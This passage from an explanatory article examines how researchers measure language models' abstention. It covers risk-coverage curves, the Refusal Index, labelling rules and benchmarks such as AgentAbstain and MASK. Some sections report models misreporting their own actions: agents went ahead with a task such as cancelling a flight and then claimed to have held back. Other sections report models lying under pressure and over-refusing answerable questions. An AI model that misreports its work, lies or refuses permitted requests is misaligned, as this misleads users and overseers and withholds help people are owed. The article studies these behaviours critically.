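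The generalised-risk area still weights some coverages more heavily than others. Generalised risk is coverage multiplied by ordinary risk, so ordinary risk at 80% coverage counts eight times as much as ordinary risk at 10%. This weighting seems closer to how people use chatbots, but no user chose it either. Traub and colleagues suggest that developers could leave out coverages they know are irrelevant when computing the area. They also deliberately keep accuracy in the measure, because a system can avoid an error by answering correctly or by abstaining.

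### Models with only one point

A risk-coverage curve assumes that the model answers every question and a separate filter decides which answers to withhold, a setup Zhang and colleagues call selective answering. A model trained to say "I don't know" makes that decision itself and produces no answers to the questions it declines. It therefore has only one coverage and one risk, which give a single point on the graph, so there is no area under a curve to measure.

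Of Zhang and colleagues' two invented models from the previous section, the one that answers 5% of questions has the better hallucination rate, and the one that answers 80% has the better accuracy. Neither score shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might match the first's 99% success rate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage. If a trained model answers 60% of questions, they set the filter's threshold so that the selective-answering system also answers 60%, then compare the two risks. When two systems give the same number of answers, the one with fewer wrong answers also has more correct ones. It is therefore better at any error penalty above zero, and the comparison doesn't require deciding how much an abstention is worth.

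The result applies only at the trained model's coverage. At another coverage the order might reverse, as it does between Estimators 1 and 2. Comparing at matched coverage also can't show which of Models A and B is better, since one answers 80 questions and the other 50. Pan and colleagues try to solve this problem with a measure they call the Refusal Index.

A system can also attempt about as many questions as it can solve without choosing the right ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that had to decide whether to attempt each maths problem or pass it to a stronger system. After training on explained examples, the model chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

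### Answering ability and distinguishing ability

If two systems start from the same model and have the same coverage, one can have a lower risk for only two reasons. Either its training improved the answers themselves, or it was better at withholding the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate these with an exact formula:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here *r₀* is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* is the coverage. *G_ans*, the answering ability, is the number of questions that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G_dis*, the distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions on questions the starting model got wrong.

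Model B's answers never changed, so its answering ability is zero. It declined 50 questions, of which the base model got 32 wrong, so its distinguishing ability is 64%. With *r₀* at 40% and *c* at 50%, the formula gives a risk of 80% − 64% = 16%, as we found earlier. Model A has a distinguishing ability of 75% (15 out of 20), but this doesn't mean it is better at choosing which questions to decline, because distinguishing ability, like risk, is comparable only at matched coverage. The base model got only 40 questions wrong, so a perfect selector would score 80% if it had to decline 50 questions and could score 100% if it had to decline 20.

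Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, the training method that rewards correct answers and penalises errors but not abstentions. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions: NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. For each of the nine combinations, they compared TruthRL with filters on the starting model's answers. The filters used three confidence estimators:

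- **Log-probability** is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer.
- **P(True)** asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True".
- **Semantic entropy** samples ten more answers and groups them by meaning. Confidence is low if the answers spread over many meanings.

| Average of nine comparisons | Distinguishing ability | Answering ability |
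|---|---|---|
| Filter with log-probability | 59.47% | 0 |
| Filter with P(True) | 74.84% | about 0 |
| Filter with semantic entropy | 84.64% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

The filters don't change the answers, so their answering ability should be zero, and the tiny deviations come from differences between runs. The published risks imply that the starting models got about 55% of questions wrong on average, so abstaining at random would have scored about 55% on distinguishing ability. Log-probability was hardly better than chance, while semantic entropy did as well as the model that had learned to abstain.

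TruthRL still had a lower average risk than the filter with semantic entropy (26.9% against 31.3%). With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, both systems answered 72.7% of the questions, and TruthRL had a risk of 16.2% against the filter's 22.1%. TruthRL's answering ability of 6.1% accounts for the whole gap, since its distinguishing ability was slightly lower than the filter's (86.2% against 86.8%). A researcher who compared TruthRL only with the log-probability filter would have concluded that it was far better at abstaining on the right questions.

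Like the honesty score, distinguishing ability has the weakness of labeling questions by the starting model's answers. If TruthRL learned a fact during training but still abstained, the abstention counts as justified. Nobody can tell how often this happens, because TruthRL gives no answer in such cases. Among the questions TruthRL did answer, training corrected more answers than it spoiled, so 84.29% is probably a little too high.

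### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could try to get it without teaching the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained each starting model on the same questions with a reward for correct answers and no option to decline, then added a filter to select which answers to give. Their best filter overall was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

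At matched coverage, TAPS with the probe had a lower average risk than all three abstention-training methods tested, including R-Tuning and UCPO. Like TruthRL, UCPO uses reinforcement learning.

| Compared with | Average risk of the trained model | Average risk of TAPS with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL, three versions | 27.4% | 26.0% |

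Even withholding the untrained model's least confident answers worked better on average than R-Tuning or UCPO. With semantic entropy as the confidence measure, this filter's risk was 23.6% at R-Tuning's coverage and 24.6% at UCPO's. The two training methods also made the model harder to adjust.

The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. TAPS had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average risk was 1.5 points lower, but this result depends on one model. On Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, TAPS had lower risk in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.05 points. On the other two models, it roughly matched TruthRL, with lower risk in eight of 18 comparisons and an average risk 0.30 points higher. This still weakens the case for abstention training, because a developer can change TAPS's coverage at any time by moving the threshold, while TruthRL's coverage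 barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B. The probe could only withhold more answers, so the combination's curve stopped at TruthRL's own coverage. Within that range, the combination was about as good as TAPS on TriviaQA. On NQ and PopQA, it was sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better near the top of the range. A developer who needs a very cautious system may therefore still benefit from abstention training.

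In the same experiments, training for accuracy raised the share of correct answers in every case, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's confidence signals worse at ranking its answers, especially for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The area under the ordinary risk-coverage curve still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and estimator, including many where the ranking had got worse. Because the area reflects both accuracy and ranking, someone who looked only at the area could easily mistake a gain in accuracy for a better ability to recognise mistakes.

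## Can the quality of abstention be measured apart from its amount?

A developer can make a model decline more questions by adding a request for caution to its prompt. Accuracy and the hallucination rate will then usually fall, and prudence and over-conservativeness will usually rise, even if the model is no better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Matched coverage avoids this problem but isn't an option for Models A and B, so comparing how well they choose which questions to decline requires a measure that doesn't depend on how many they decline.

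### Precision and recall

Two candidate measures of quality are the precision of a model's abstentions (the share that are justified) and their recall (the share of unknown questions they cover).

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% (15 of 20) | 37.5% (15 of 40) |
| Model B | 64% (32 of 50) | 80% (32 of 40) |
| Always abstains | 40% (40 of 100) | 100% (40 of 40) |

Model A has the higher precision and Model B the higher recall. We would expect the same pattern from two models with equally good judgement if one were more cautious. A model with some sense of what it knows first declines the questions it is least sure of. Most of those are unknown, so precision starts high. As the model gets more cautious, it also declines questions it is more likely to know, so precision falls towards the share of unknown questions in the test, while recall rises or stays the same.

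Precision also depends on the mix of questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on unanswerable questions, reports precision close to 1 for most models on most of its datasets and infers that they rarely abstain too much. But in the version of the running example with 600 known questions, Model A's precision drops from 75% to 23% although its behaviour is the same. F1 doesn't help much either, because the benchmark's F1 rankings mostly matched its recall rankings, and recall goes up whenever a model becomes more cautious.

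### AUROC

If a system gives every answer a confidence score, a researcher can measure, without choosing a threshold, how well those scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of right answers the system keeps against the share of wrong answers it keeps as the threshold loosens. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) explains that the area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

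Here the positive examples are right answers and the negative ones are wrong answers. Random scores give an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%. Both estimators in the ten-answer example have an AUROC of 67% (14 of 21 pairs).

A chatbot that says "I don't know" gives a yes-or-no decision, not a score. Asking it the same question many times and counting how often it declines would give a score, but this takes a lot of computation on a benchmark with thousands of questions. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to get similar information from two runs.

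### How the Refusal Index works

For each question, a model has some probability of refusing to answer and some probability of being wrong if it has to answer. The Refusal Index is the Spearman rank correlation between these two probabilities, so it measures how closely the ranking of questions by one matches the ranking by the other. The index is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no relationship between them.

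Neither probability is visible in a single run, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index in four steps:

1. They ask every question with a prompt that lets the model decline.
2. They ask the declined questions again with a prompt that demands an answer. If the model still declines, they count the answer as wrong.
3. They sort the questions into a two-by-two table, by whether the model declined at first and whether its answer was wrong.
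4. They estimate the correlation that would produce this table.

The last step assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its difficulty. Each score follows a bell curve. The model declines when the first score is above one cut-off, and its answer is wrong when the second is above another. The refusal rate *r* and the error rate *μ* with forced answers determine the cut-offs:

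τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r), τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve with that share below it. The remaining unknown is the correlation *ρ* between the two scores. The method picks the value that best fits the table, which in a case like ours is the one that makes

P(Z_R > τ_R and Z_W > τ_W)

equal to the share of questions that the model declined and would have got wrong. A standard formula then converts *ρ* to a rank correlation:

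Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

This way of linking two quantities is called a Gaussian copula. It assumes a form for the dependence between the two probabilities but not for their individual distributions.

| Questions out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, wrong when forced | 15 | 32 |
| Declined, right when forced | 5 | 18 |
| Answered wrongly | 25 | 8 |
| Answered correctly | 55 | 42 |
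| Declined and wrong, expected by chance | 8 | 20 |
| Fitted correlation ρ | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| **Refusal Index** | **0.57** | **0.69** |

By this measure, Model B is both more cautious and better at choosing what to decline. If it declined only 20 questions with *ρ* still at 0.71, the formula predicts that about 16.6 of them would be unknown, compared with 15 for Model A. Model B's honesty score would fall from 75.0 to 67.8, even though we assumed its judgement stayed the same. The honesty score therefore depends on both the quality and the amount of abstention, although random abstention can't raise it.

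### Stability across prompts

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. They varied each model's caution with four prompts, which had different instructions and different numbers of refusals among their ten worked examples (none, one, four or six). They calculated each score's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation across the four prompts divided by its average. A lower value means a more stable score.

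| Score on SimpleQA | Average coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| Refusal Index | 0.09 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 0.19 |
| F-score | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 0.31 |
| Refusal rate | 0.39 |
| Weighted score | 0.47 |

These averages cover only five models. The index was very stable for four of them, but for Gemma-3-12B its coefficient was 0.23. The 0.47 for the weighted score, which subtracts a fixed amount for every attempt, isn't very meaningful. That score can be close to zero or negative, so dividing by its average can make ordinary variation look large. The F-score is a fairer comparison, and the index varied about 60% less than it did.

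Pan and colleagues also checked the two-run shortcut by sampling 100 responses to each SimpleQA question and using the share that were not refusals as a confidence score. The Refusal Index had an 85% correlation with this score's AUROC, the strongest of any measure they compared. This is good evidence that two runs can replace 100 for comparing models, though both measures rely on the same refusal behaviour.

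The index correlated only weakly with accuracy (R² was about 0.24, where 1 would mean accuracy predicts the index perfectly). Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 shared the highest index, 0.52, but answered only 2% and 9% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did.

They also report no strong correlation between the index and the refusal rate, but their published results for the 16 models show one of about 0.5. Without the two Claude models, which declined 93% and 85% of questions, it is about 0.3. More cautious models may have better judgement, or the index may not fully remove the effect of caution.

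### Stability of the rankings

A score can be stable for each model and still rank the models differently from one test to the next. Pan and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed across eight settings, the four SimpleQA prompts and four other benchmarks, using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same ranking. They then repeated the calculation after statistically removing the part of each score that accuracy or the refusal rate could explain.

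| Effect removed | Refusal Index | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Refusal rate | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The paper gives 0.25 as the value for random rankings. Without adjustment, the F-score ranks models far more consistently than the index. Much of that consistency comes from accuracy, since a model that is more accurate than others on one test is usually more accurate on another. The index is more consistent than the F-score after adjusting for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and refusal rate, but less consistent after adjusting for refusal rate alone. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's claim that the index gives consistent rankings independent of both.

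A model's index also varies between tasks. For the five models tested with background passages, it averaged 0.56 when the passage supported a false statement and 0.24 when passages contradicted each other. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.70 on the first task and 0.17 on the second. A developer can't assume that a model that abstains well on trivia will also do so when working with documents.

### Probabilities and single decisions

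The index is defined using the probability that a model declines each question, but Pan and colleagues estimate it from a single decision per question. They treat that decision as the one the model would always make, although the models in these experiments ran at a setting that makes their responses vary.

Suppose that on half of the questions a model has a 40% chance of declining and a 40% chance of being wrong, and on the other half both chances are 60%. The two probabilities rank the questions identically, so by definition the index is 1. If the two outcomes are otherwise independent, then on 26% of all questions the model will decline and also be wrong when forced to answer, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. The two-run estimate is then about 0.06. This case is extreme, but it shows that inconsistent decisions, as well as poor judgement, can produce a low estimate.

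*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) deals with the same kind of noise when comparing a small model's refusals before and after training. It runs each model with five random seeds and checks how closely the original model's refusal rates agree across runs. That agreement limits how closely any trained model's rates could match the original's.

The paper's results for Qwen3-32B are also hard to reconcile. Three confidence estimators, including the one based on repeated refusals, had an AUROC above 0.91 on a mixed set of questions, which is close to a perfect ranking. Yet the model's index on SimpleQA was only 0.34. Pan and colleagues say this index reflects overconfidence, but a rank correlation doesn't measure overconfidence, because a model that declined far too rarely could still decline exactly the questions it was worst at. The gap between the two results seems more likely to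 come from the different questions and the randomness of single decisions.

The estimate also depends on the Gaussian copula. Statisticians have long used the same calculation, called tetrachoric correlation, to infer a hidden correlation from two yes-or-no variables. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) describes it as an unnatural measure unless a roughly normal distribution produced the data.

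Pan and colleagues compared four kinds of copula and found that the Gaussian fitted best on average. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, a two-by-two table has only one free number, and several kinds of copula can match it exactly. The Student-t copula includes the Gaussian as a limiting case, so its best fit should never be worse than the Gaussian's. Yet the paper reports a worse average fit for the Student-t, which suggests a problem in the fitting.

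According to the paper's appendix on limitations, the index requires a model that follows instructions both to decline and to answer, and it doesn't apply to safety refusals. It also needs about 25% more questions than the F-score to be as stable. The reported intervals are wide for some models, such as 0.41 to 0.63 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma-3-12B's reported index of 0.25 lies outside its interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

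### Forced answers

The second run assumes that a forced answer shows what the model would have said if it had not declined. To check that changing the prompt didn't change the answers much, Pan and colleagues compared answers under both prompts and found that their correctness matched more than 90% of the time. But they could compare only questions the model answered under both prompts, so the check doesn't cover the questions it declined, where the assumption matters most.

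Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B was right on only 10.94% of the questions it had declined when it was forced to answer them, compared with 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer. Most of its abstentions were therefore justified, in the sense that it would otherwise have answered wrongly.

Offering a model a way to decline can suppress answers that would have been right. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to several tests. On FLD, a test of logical deduction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose "Unknown" 42.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%. If its other answers stayed the same, about 60% of those abstentions replaced correct answers. On MMLU, a test of academic questions, it chose "Unknown" only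 1.4% of the time. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao et al., 2026) likewise found that allowing "unsure" as an answer can suppress correct answers the model has little confidence in.

The forced run is still the most direct evidence of whether an abstention lost a correct answer. But these results mean that a false abstention may reflect the wording of the prompt more than the model's estimate of whether it would be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first forces answers to 1,000 questions, then repeats the same questions with an option to abstain. It fits a curve that predicts abstention from the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The curve gives separate estimates of how high the model's confidence threshold is and how sharply abstention responds to confidence.

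### Knowledge and self-knowledge

Psychologists have tried for decades to separate how much people know from how well they judge their own knowledge. Fleming and Lau warn in *How to measure metacognition* (2014) that ordinary correlations between confidence and accuracy can also reflect response biases. They review alternatives based on signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the threshold for choosing between them.

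Removing the threshold may not be enough, though. Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that someone who is better at a task also has more information for judging their own answers. A higher AUROC may therefore just reflect greater skill at the task. They recommend meta-d′, the level of skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing this by the model's actual skill gives a ratio that is 1 if the model uses all the available information. GPT-5 and two other models scored below 1 on all three of the paper's two-choice tasks.

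Even that ratio isn't fully independent. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found that a tendency to give higher confidence ratings has a low to medium effect on it, raising the ratio. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that the ratio doesn't apply to open-ended questions, because they don't offer a choice between two answers. Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the model's confidence is known. On TriviaQA, the least accurate of four small models had the most informative confidence, and the most accurate had the least informative.

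In practice, AUROC may be only weakly linked to accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found a correlation of 0.03 between the two across 523 image classifiers. The link could be stronger among language models or on other tasks.

### Choosing a model

Suppose a developer could measure the quality of abstention perfectly. These SimpleQA results from Pan and colleagues show why that wouldn't be enough to choose a model:

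| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 6% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 26% | 36% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 60% | 6% | 0.28 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has by far the highest index, but Qwen3-235B gives 29 more correct answers per 100 questions and 20 more wrong ones. Claude is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.45 times the benefit of a correct one. The index doesn't account for this ratio of harm to benefit or for how many useful answers the model gives. In the published code, a model that never declines gets an index of 0, even if it answers every question correctly.

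A developer could choose between two models by the index alone if both have the same accuracy when forced to answer and the developer can adjust how often each declines. The model with the higher index should then give more correct answers at every refusal rate, provided the copula assumption holds. The developer would still need an error penalty to decide how often the chosen model should decline.

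## How do the labels, the grader and the idea of help shape the result?

Every score so far starts from a table of counts, such as "18 known questions declined". To fill in that table, researchers must decide which questions a model knows, which replies are abstentions, and what counts as honesty or help. These decisions can change a model's score, and sometimes its rank, even if its replies stay the same.

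### When does a model know an answer?

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and gets it right three times. The label depends on the rule:

| Rule for calling a question known | Label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 10 answers is right | known |
| At least 7 of 10 answers are right | unknown |
| All 10 answers are right | unknown |
| One answer, given with randomness turned off, is right | could be either |

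Yang and colleagues used the first rule to write training examples for their Absolute method, Song and colleagues used the second, and Cheng and colleagues used the third. The last rule roughly tests whether the model's most likely answer is right, so the label depends on how much the wrong answers vary. If all seven wrong answers are different, the right answer is probably the most likely one and the question counts as known. If five of the seven agree, the question probably counts as unknown.

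Choosing a threshold also means judging how heavily to penalize errors. By the break-even rule, a 10% threshold corresponds to an error penalty of about 0.11, and a 70% threshold to one of about 2.3.

In the running example, Model B declined 18 questions that the base model had answered correctly. Suppose that on 10 of those questions, the base model would be right only three times in ten. A 70% rule would move them to the unknown group, leaving 50 known and 50 unknown questions. Model B's over-conservativeness would fall from 30% to 16%, its prudence would rise from 80% to 84%, and its honesty score would rise from 75 to 84.

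Yang and colleagues used two different rules in the same experiment to decide whether the model knew an answer. The Absolute method trained the model to answer any question it had got right at least once in ten tries, but the scores were based on a single answer with randomness turned off. A question the model had got right three times in ten therefore counted as known in training, but as unknown in the test if that single answer was wrong. A model that followed its training perfectly would answer the question and get a lower prudence score for doing so.

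The two rules may disagree often. The base model's single answer was wrong for half of the training questions, but the paper describes only about 25% of the training questions as ones the model could hardly be expected to know the answers to. If that figure comes from the ten-answer rule, the rules disagree on at least a quarter of the training set.

Lucky guesses can also cause questions to be wrongly labelled "known". The base model got 47.2% of the four-option MMLU questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew only about 30% and got another 18% or so by luck. More than a third of its "known" questions would then be lucky guesses, and the over-conservativeness score would penalise a later model for correctly answering "I don't know" to them.

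This makes one of the paper's results hard to interpret. On multiple-choice questions, the trained models rarely declined to answer, and Multisample had a prudence of only 9.5%. Adding 284 MMLU questions to its training raised its prudence to 79.0%, but also raised its over-conservativeness from 4.2% to 44.6%. Some of the abstentions counted as over-conservative may have been honest admissions that the model didn't know the answer.

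*Stick to What You Know* applies a stricter test to single claims within longer answers. The test uses five questions about each claim and samples two answers to each. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. If each answer had a 30% chance of being right and every wrong answer contradicted the claim, the claim would pass less than 1% of the time.

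### Comparing models that have different labels

When the labels come from each model's own answers, each model is scored against a different set of labels. Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat with the Confidence-Verb method and tested them on TriviaQA. The last two columns convert their rates into questions per 100, assuming that training did not otherwise change the answers.

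| Model size (parameters) | Base accuracy | Honesty score | False abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 69.1% | 72.3 | 7.9 | 13.6 |
| 13 billion | 73.7% | 74.1 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
| 70 billion | 84.6% | 71.3 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Of the three models, the largest has the fewest false abstentions and the fewest wrong answers, but also the lowest honesty score. It has about 15 unknown questions per 100 and declines about half of them, while the smallest model has 31 and declines 56%.

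### Questions that are unanswerable by design

Researchers can avoid labels that depend on a particular model by writing questions that no model should answer, as in UnknownBench. AbstentionBench is much larger, with 35,000 unanswerable questions in six scenarios, according to *AgentAbstain*. AbstentionBench found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining, and that using larger models did not solve the problem.

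A lower rate of abstention on such questions can reflect worse judgment or just less caution. AgentAbstain separates the two in newer models that use tools to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. It has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the model can carry out one task as asked, while the other task has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail or a broken tool.

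A model passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and either refuses or asks for clarification on the second. A model that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%.

The benchmark also reports how well each model distinguishes the two kinds of task (d′, where higher is better) and how strongly it leans towards acting (c, where zero is neutral).

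| Earlier and later model | Correct abstentions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | 52.1% to 42.8% | 1.27 to 1.32 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 67.8% to 61.1% | 1.37 to 1.78 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro | 43.6% to 65.4% | 1.49 to 2.06 | 0.85 to 0.56 |

GPT-5.5 abstained correctly less often than GPT-5.4, although it was better at distinguishing tasks it should decline from tasks it should attempt. A test containing only tasks that should be declined would have ranked GPT-5.5 below GPT-5.4. Reasoning fine-tuning may have had a similar effect in AbstentionBench by making models more likely to answer.

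Designers can also be wrong about what a model knows. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the models' training, obscure facts and values deleted from a document. They treated every question as unknown to all 14 models in their analysis, but 23.6% of the replies to the questions about obscure facts were correct and unhedged.

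Their main score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ), depends heavily on this label. Three quarters of the score comes from two measures, the share of replies that decline or hedge and the share that avoid an unhedged false answer. Together these give 0.75 points for declining or hedging, 0.45 for a correct unhedged answer and nothing for a wrong unhedged one. A model therefore scores highest on this part of the EHQ by declining or hedging, even when it is certain of the answer.

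Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses every question gets full marks on both measures, and say the score must be paired with a test of usefulness. They ran such a test for the document questions by putting the deleted values back. Models declined or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was there, so they weren't refusing everything. The study didn't run this test for the other three categories.

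### Which replies count as abstentions?

Yang and colleagues detected abstentions by searching each reply for six phrases: "I apologize", "not aware of", "not familiar with", "not make sense", "I'm not able to" and "however, I must point out". The list doesn't include "I don't know", so a reply that said only that would count as a wrong answer.

This matters little for the trained models, which learned a stock apology that contains two of the phrases. But the base model wasn't trained to use that wording, so its prudence score of zero may be partly due to the list. Matching against the list can also count answers as abstentions, such as "I apologize for the confusion, the capital is Canberra."

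The honesty score can fail to penalize replies that make no sense. When the researchers gave Qwen-Chat-7B the prompt that permits abstention, it stopped returning valid replies and its accuracy fell from 44.4% to 1.5%. Its honesty score stayed at 50, because the invalid replies contained none of the phrases that signal abstention and so counted as attempts to answer.

Hedged answers are harder to classify. The Confidence-Verb method teaches a model to write "I'm really not sure about this, but" before some answers. Yang and colleagues count such a response as an ordinary answer, right or wrong. Şenol and colleagues would group it with the abstentions and give it 0.75 points even if the answer were false. A model could get full marks on both of Şenol and colleagues' restraint measures by putting a recognised hedge before every answer.

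Şenol and colleagues also used fixed rules to classify replies, then had two people independently label a sample of 560. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. With four categories (abstention, hedge, correct and wrong), kappa was 0.91 between the two people but only 0.41 between the rules and the final human labels. The rules' agreement with the human labels rose to 0.67 when the task was only to separate abstentions and hedges from plain answers.

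On average, the rules underestimated the share of abstentions and hedges by about 14 points. The error also differed between developers, by about 12 points in favour of the Claude models, which took the top four places. The same four stayed on top when the researchers rescored the sample with human labels, though some models moved by up to three places. This is only a rough check because the sample had just 40 replies per model.

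A technical fault had a larger effect. About a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies stopped mid-sentence, and the rules classified the fragments as answers. The model came last when the researchers scored the fragments that way and sixth when they allowed for the missing text. They left the model out of the ranking.

Abstentions also affect the remaining quarter of the EHQ, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This part uses only unhedged answers, so each category counts in proportion to how many of its questions the model answered without hedging. When Şenol and colleagues weighted the four categories equally instead, Claude 5 Sonnet fell from first place to fourth. The top four overall scores were less than 0.04 apart, so a small change was enough to cause this drop. Neither weighting is clearly right, because equal weights give a lot of influence to categories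 in which a model answered very few questions.

### Silence and late refusals

A model that carries out tasks can also stop without saying anything. AgentAbstain checks a log of the model's actions and has another model, GPT-5.4, judge its final message. On the tasks that models should have declined, these were the results:

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
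| Held back but did not say so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The benchmark counts silent inaction as a failure because the user learns nothing from it. It arguably deserves some credit, since it does no damage. Giving it half credit hardly changes the ranking: the new ranking has a rank correlation of 0.958 with the original. Giving it full credit lowers the correlation to 0.809.

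Kimi K2.5, which stopped silently in 37.6% of these runs, gains the most from full credit, rising 24.1 points from 33.5% to 57.6%. Claude Opus 4.7, which usually explained why it had stopped, gains only 5 points and falls from a near tie for first place to fifth.

A judge that reads only the final message is not enough, as the last row of the table shows. Several models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Such a judge could accept the final message as an abstention, although the user had already lost the flight.

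During development, the judge at first failed to recognise partial abstentions, in which a model does the safe parts of a task and declines the rest, so the researchers also added these to its instructions. The final judge disagreed with the majority of human annotators on only 4 of 200 replies. Other judges gave different scores, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.4% of pairs with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.2% with GLM-5.

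Repeating a test can also change the result. In three runs of Kimi K2.5 with the usual source of randomness turned off, 37.3% of its results on the tasks it should decline varied between runs, though its overall score moved by only 3.3 points. Short trivia questions are probably more stable than long tasks, but this variation is a reason to be careful with labels based on a single answer.

### Is a sincere mistake dishonest?

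A model that repeats a falsehood it learned from its training data is saying what it believes, which many people would call honest but mistaken. Yang and colleagues' score counts this as a failure of honesty, because it labels the question as unknown, which means the model should have declined to answer.

They defend this as a simplification. They think a model's wrong answer to a general knowledge question, such as those in TriviaQA, is more likely to be an invention than a false belief. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They also assume that models rarely give a false answer when they know the right one, unless their training or the situation prompts them to.

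In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,500 scenarios that give them a reason to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They also asked each model about the same fact in neutral terms, at least three times, to find out what it believed. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. They measured accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

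The two approaches treat the same behaviour differently:

| Behaviour | Yang and colleagues' honesty score | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Believes something false and says it | failure | honest but inaccurate |
| Has no settled belief and guesses wrongly | failure | not a lie |
| Knows the answer but avoids giving it | failure | not a lie |
| Knows the answer but says something false under pressure | not tested | lie |

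Among the ten models in MASK's main table, all from early 2025 or before, the share of scenarios with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A test that counted every false statement as dishonest could have hidden this lower honesty, because larger models make fewer mistakes.

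MASK doesn't replace a score for abstention. Its honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues therefore also report how often models were openly honest. No model shown was openly honest more than 46% of the time. Their automated grading is also imperfect, agreeing with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

For ordinary trivia, Yang and colleagues' assumption seems reasonable, because nothing in the question encourages the model to lie. But a high honesty score is weak evidence of whether a model would answer truthfully under pressure.

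### What counts as help?

The over-conservativeness score measures help as correct answers to short factual questions. "I'm not able to give the dose, but the leaflet in the box lists it" counts the same as a bare refusal, although it tells the user where to look. The two replies would also score the same if the base model had been wrong.

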